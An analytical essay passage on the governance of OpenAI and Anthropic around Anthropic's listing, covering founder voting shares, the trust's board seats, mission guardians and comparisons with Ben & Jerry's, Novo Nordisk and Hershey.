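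The proportions were similar in the 1920s, when Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers with an investment worth less than 2% of the business. But the bank had to buy its voting shares, whereas the Founder LLC's share is separate from any investment.

The pledge would also change the founders' incentives by cutting their share of the cost of Jensen and Meckling's $100 perk from $10 to $2. A perk worth $5 to them would leave them worse off before the gifts and better off after them, although it wastes $95 either way. These figures are for the seven founders combined. A founder who enjoyed the perk alone would bear about $1.40 of its cost before the gifts and 28 cents after them.

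This is the standard case against separating votes from ownership, but the same arithmetic applies to spending on safety. If delaying a model cost Anthropic $100 million, the founders' share of the loss would fall from $10 million to $2 million once they had given most of their stock away. With a smaller stake, they lose less money by being cautious, just as they do by being self-indulgent. Agency theory does not predict which they will choose, because that depends on what they want besides money.

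Still, the pledge weakens their interest in profit less than one might expect from the percentages. At $83 a share, each founder would keep about $4 billion. A founder who cares about the charities receiving the other 80% also has a reason to want those shares to rise. And a founder who gives stock away may keep its votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

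### Who can remove whom

Outside shareholders cannot remove any director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders can elect three directors but cannot by themselves remove the trust's four. The trustees can remove those four, with an exception for one seat.

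The exception concerns one of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that can claim an exemption, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

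Without this seat, the trust and the founders would each choose three directors. The trust's majority therefore depends on an appointment that a committee including a founder can challenge and that the staff can decide.

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei as chief executive, they would need a majority of the board to dismiss him. With all seven seats full, their four directors could do it if they all agreed. If one of those four seats were empty, they would also need the vote of a director whom the founders' share can elect. If the empty seat were the designated one, the nominating committee could challenge the trustees' candidate for it. Even if the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he could remain a director with the founders' support. Anthropic's employees may have a vote, which OpenAI's employees lacked when they settled the 2023 fight between its board and its chief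 executive.

Investors also seem to have lost the power to end the trust. Any change that needs a majority of the general vote now needs the founders' share, because all other shares together carry 49.9% of that vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker reported that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. Neither account settles whether outside shareholders kept a separate route, such as a vote that excludes the Class F share. If they did not, the power to end the trust, which protected investors from the trustees, now belongs to the founders and employees. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders'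 special shares, so it could not have created them without shareholders' knowledge.

Outside shareholders would gain some power if the Class F share lapsed. They would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect the other four. The shareholders would gain this power slowly because the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once widely used to delay hostile takeovers.

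### Is the insulation worth its price?

The argument for insulating Anthropic from its shareholders is that doing so protects the public. A diversified investor can accept a small chance that one company causes a catastrophe in return for a large expected profit, while most of the people who would suffer have no say. Directors protected from shareholders can refuse to take that risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Dividing control between the founders and the trustees also has some merit, because the founders cannot fill the board by themselves and the trustees cannot take over the company's management.

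Investors have not obviously suffered from similar arrangements. Lichtenberg cited figures on dual-class companies from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. These companies have more than one class of shares, usually so that founders keep most of the votes. In 2025, 41% of American listings were dual-class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with dual-class shares returned roughly 19 percentage points more than similar stocks in the three years after listing, and those with a single class returned 2.4 points less.

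That difference may have nothing to do with voting rights, because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, while founders who badly need money cannot. Three years is also too short to show the effects of a founder staying too long. Ritter's figures are good evidence that investors can do well without control, but they don't measure whether the public also does well.

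The case against insulation is that it protects bad judgment as well as good. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Four trustees were in office at the listing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, and it weakens an argument for insulation based on the unusual dangers of AI.

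Although Anthropic is insulated from shareholders' votes, its funders and suppliers can still have leverage over it, as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023 without a vote. Rijo reported in October that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Several of the companies that bought Class N shares also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to push Anthropic toward a decision, and Anthropic has plenty of cash after the listing. But about $70.7 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026.

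## Do controllers who answer to no owner serve the mission better?

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation and the trustees of Anthropic choose their own successors, and both can put a social mission ahead of investors' profits. Fried and Reiter call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Most scholars who have studied these guardians expect them to do too little, because investors, suppliers and staff can pressure them even without votes. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much and damage both investors and the mission.

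### Pressure without votes

In an older theory, shareholders are the reason a company abandons its principles, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift" in 2017. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder would gain $50 by selling to the bidder, and would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution. But if her decision has one chance in a thousand of settling the outcome, refusing is worth only $1 to her on average, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. The board foresees this and starts polluting first, so that the bidder has no extra profit to offer them.

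OpenAI and Anthropic have protected themselves against that kind of bidder. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against the wrong people and that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own part of the company and also provide something it can't do without. An employee who receives only a salary usually prefers caution, since she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares give her a large part of the gain, and a skilled AI developer can quickly find another job if the gamble fails.

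Superstakeholders can also do more than sell their shares. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The employee share sale that the 2023 crisis had endangered went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The sale gave employees a strong financial motive for wanting Altman back, but that doesn't prove money was their main motive. They may also have been loyal to him, or angry at directors who would not explain themselves. The note is explicitly speculative on this point.

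One remedy it considers is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. But somebody would have to measure safety, and the usual three-year performance period is short for dangers that might take decades to appear. Another remedy is to pay people in cash borrowed on unusual terms. Under one proposal, the company would not have to repay the debt if it met its social goals, and under another, cheap debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing everyone else's stake. The main obstacle was that few private investors would accept such terms. Anthropic can now sell to the public as well, but it would need a great many generous buyers.

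The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita emphasised the need for capital in a December 2023 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. As Matteo Gatti explained in a review for the legal site Jotwell, Tallarita thought that a company with an airtight ban on pursuing profit would attract less money than rivals that left the matter vague. The ban also would not bind the company's staff, so Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his colleagues. Tallarita wanted companies to keep experimenting with their boards, but thought existential risks called for legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

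Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, adds that a director may neglect safety because she fails to recognise a danger, not only because she wants something else more. Removing her financial stake helps only with competing motives. It may make her more likely to miss a danger, since an outsider usually knows less about the product than the founders do. OpenAI's safety committee may have lacked such knowledge in the summer of 2026, when it was unclear whether anyone had told it about the early signs of the Hugging Face attack.

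Weiss also doubts that profit caps restrain the investors who matter most. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to new products or to win customers for their own services. A cloud provider that has reached its cap can still profit from the computing that the AI company buys.

Tallarita and Weiss worried that unusual structures would drive away investors. Anthropic is evidence against this, since investors put a huge sum into shares that gave them little or no control. But its charter allows it to pursue profit, and investors may have bought the shares because they expect it to. Anthropic also still depends on outside funds. Lévesque cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

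Lévesque's finding that AI companies favour money also applies to Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company without guardians. If that is right, the guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic have changed little. But the comparison can't show how those two companies would have behaved without guardians, and OpenAI's committee has at least delayed some models.

### The ice cream precedent

Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit. It was Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, which the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to give Ben & Jerry's an eleven-member board. Nine members were independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever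 appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand.

Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. Israeli law prevented the licensee from refusing customers because of where they lived, so he could not stop selling in the territories while continuing to sell in Israel. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel under "a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned it.

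At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. The licensee whose sales the directors had tried to end sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him stronger rights than he had before. He could now permanently sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in both Israel and the territories.

The board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

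Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and harm to the mission "double trouble", and they also see it in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. An executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The investors nearly lost everything. Altman returned, but Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, eventually left to start competing companies. Journalists had described both as more concerned about safety than Altman, so OpenAI may have become less safe.

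Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors appointed by people with money at stake. They describe guardians as "agents without principals". Nobody can dismiss them, and their pay can't be tied to results because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Berle objected to Dodd's proposals in 1932 for much the same reason.

Their remedy is to give shareholders a kill switch like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023. They expect the threat alone to deter most unreasonable behaviour. They also think that if humanity were really in danger, investors would leave the guardians in place, either because they agreed with the guardians or feared public criticism and government intervention.

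### How much do two crises prove?

Some of the harm at Unilever had other causes. Fried and Reiter report that its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results that month, and a news story they cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention the chief executive's departure, which followed a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are better evidence of harm from the board's decision, because they were direct responses to it.

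The directors also made some progress on their mission. In a settlement with the board, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and, under a later amendment, to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct support for them. Fried and Reiter count these payments as a cost the directors extracted from Unilever. They also benefited the cause the directors had taken up, although the two sides later went to court over whether Unilever had kept its promises.

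The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman should be judged by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the board had left him alone. Sutskever had lost confidence in Altman before the dismissal and might have left anyway. If the directors acted mainly because they thought Altman was misleading them, they did what ordinary boards sometimes do to chief executives they don't trust.

Only three companies fit Fried and Reiter's definition, and the two without a kill switch, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both had a crisis. Ben & Jerry's had guardians for about 25 years, and OpenAI has had them alongside investors for nearly eight. That is two crises in about 33 combined years, or roughly one every 16 years, and nobody has worked out a comparable figure for ordinary boards. Fried and Reiter accept that some guardians might work well indefinitely.

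Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but did not say which dispute or who had hired him. The paper's account of Ben & Jerry's relies heavily on Unilever's court filings. This is a reason to be cautious about its claims about the directors' motives, but the main events are well documented.

Another explanation that fits both crises at least as well is that the guardians had enough formal power to start a fight but too little practical power to win it. Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's operations and could give the licensee what he needed, while OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. On this reading, the guardians did too much and achieved too little because they misjudged how far the company depended on people they did not control. A kill switch would make them more cautious about starting such fights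 but would not help them win.

It would also weaken the guardians when the mission was expensive. Investors have the strongest reason to remove guardians who are costing them a lot of money, and before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, a justified delay can look much like an unreasonable one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and that Anthropic's lack of a public crisis might be due to its youth or to the people who run it.

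Fried and Reiter expected any future company with guardians to copy Anthropic's switch. Since then, Anthropic's outside shareholders appear to have lost the ability to use it. Fried and Reiter's paper gives good evidence that guardians can defeat their own purposes, but much less reason to think investors would protect the mission better.

### Controllers that live on dividends

Controllers who choose their own successors have had less turmoil where their mission depends on the company making money. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, has public shareholders, but a foundation appoints most of its directors. The foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and other scientific and social causes. It meets the first aim largely by keeping control, and it pays for the others with money from the company.

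Foundations control many other Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises a 2021 study by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, which found that such companies were relatively profitable. They seemed to do better when there was some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers, and when the foundation's directors thought of themselves as "virtual owners".

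The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness by the first standard. According to the note, Anthropic would probably not meet the second standard because of its trustees' short terms and two early departures, but one of the original five trustees was still serving when the company listed its shares.

These foundations conflict less with investors because they do their good works with the profits, while OpenAI's mission concerns the effects of the product itself. Suppose a project would earn $1 billion and do $400 million of harm to the public. A foundation that owns 26% of the company and exists to fund hospitals receives $260 million from the project. It approves, as the other shareholders would. A foundation that exists to prevent the harm compares the same $260 million with $400 million and refuses, which costs the other shareholders $740 million. If it owns a fraction s of a company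 whose project would earn π and do harm h, it approves only when:

s × π > h

A larger stake therefore aligns the foundation's interests more closely with the investors', but also increases the harm the foundation will tolerate. Anthropic's trust has no stake, so any harm is reason enough for its trustees to refuse, unless they also give weight to investors' profits, as their purpose allows. OpenAI's rules on safety decisions are meant to achieve the same result by forbidding the company's directors to count the $260 million.

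A controller can cost investors money even when its interests match theirs. A charitable trust that supports a school for needy children controls the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, with about 80% of the votes. The trustees' duty is to raise money for the school.

In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling stake in Hershey and spread the trust's money over other investments. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would hurt the local community, and obtained a preliminary injunction. The trustees dropped the plan, and the shares fell to $65.00.

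Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used these events to estimate what the trust's control cost. Theirs was an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return one would have expected from the movement of the wider market:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The researchers found an abnormal return of more than 25% when the trustees announced the sale and of nearly −12% after they cancelled it, according to Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet*. From these returns, they estimated that blocking the sale preserved about $850 million in agency costs at the trust and destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, a loss shared by pupils at the school the trust funds.

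The size and timing of the price changes are strong evidence that investors expected to gain from a change of control. They are weaker evidence for Klick and Sitkoff's further conclusion that society as a whole lost, because a buyer might have made some of its money by cutting jobs in the town, and the share price would not reflect the town's loss. The trustees had also proposed the sale themselves before a public official stopped them, so they were not simply trying to keep control.

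### Who can enforce the mission?

Anyone who thinks a PBC's directors have neglected its mission has little legal recourse. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporate statute, directors satisfy their balancing duty if their decision is informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Fried and Reiter point out that the statute doesn't set the weights directors must use in that balancing. Directors could give profit a weight of a third or a fifth, and Anthropic's directors could always put it first.

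Section 367 limits which shareholders can sue over the balance. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares, which was about $10 billion worth at the valuation in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83.

Anthropic's listing therefore gave outside shareholders very little say over its directors but made the directors much easier to sue. A wealthy donor who thought the company was neglecting safety could buy enough shares to bring a suit. She would probably lose, because section 365 gives directors so much discretion.

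Anthropic's trust is no easier to police. Because it has no beneficiaries who could sue, its founding agreement has to give someone else the power to enforce it. Anthropic's advisers said in 2023 that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow a profitable risk.

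The OpenAI Foundation's donors generally can't sue to enforce its directors' duties either, because Delaware, where it is incorporated, leaves that to the attorney general and the directors. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene if the Foundation appointed company directors who acted against the mission, or failed to remove them. But they doubt the two offices have the will, the means or the political influence to do it well. The concessions the attorneys general won in 2025 suggest that they have some of all three, at least when OpenAI needs their consent.

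The Hershey case raises a different concern, that an attorney general may enforce something other than the charity's mission. Pennsylvania's attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", and used that principle to protect a town's economy at the expense of a school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* criticises the argument as novel and says it turned basic trust law upside down. Klick and Sitkoff also see the case as evidence of shortcomings in how attorneys general supervise charities. The argument would be easier to make about OpenAI, whose stated beneficiary is all of humanity, but the attorneys general who would make it answer to the voters of two American states.
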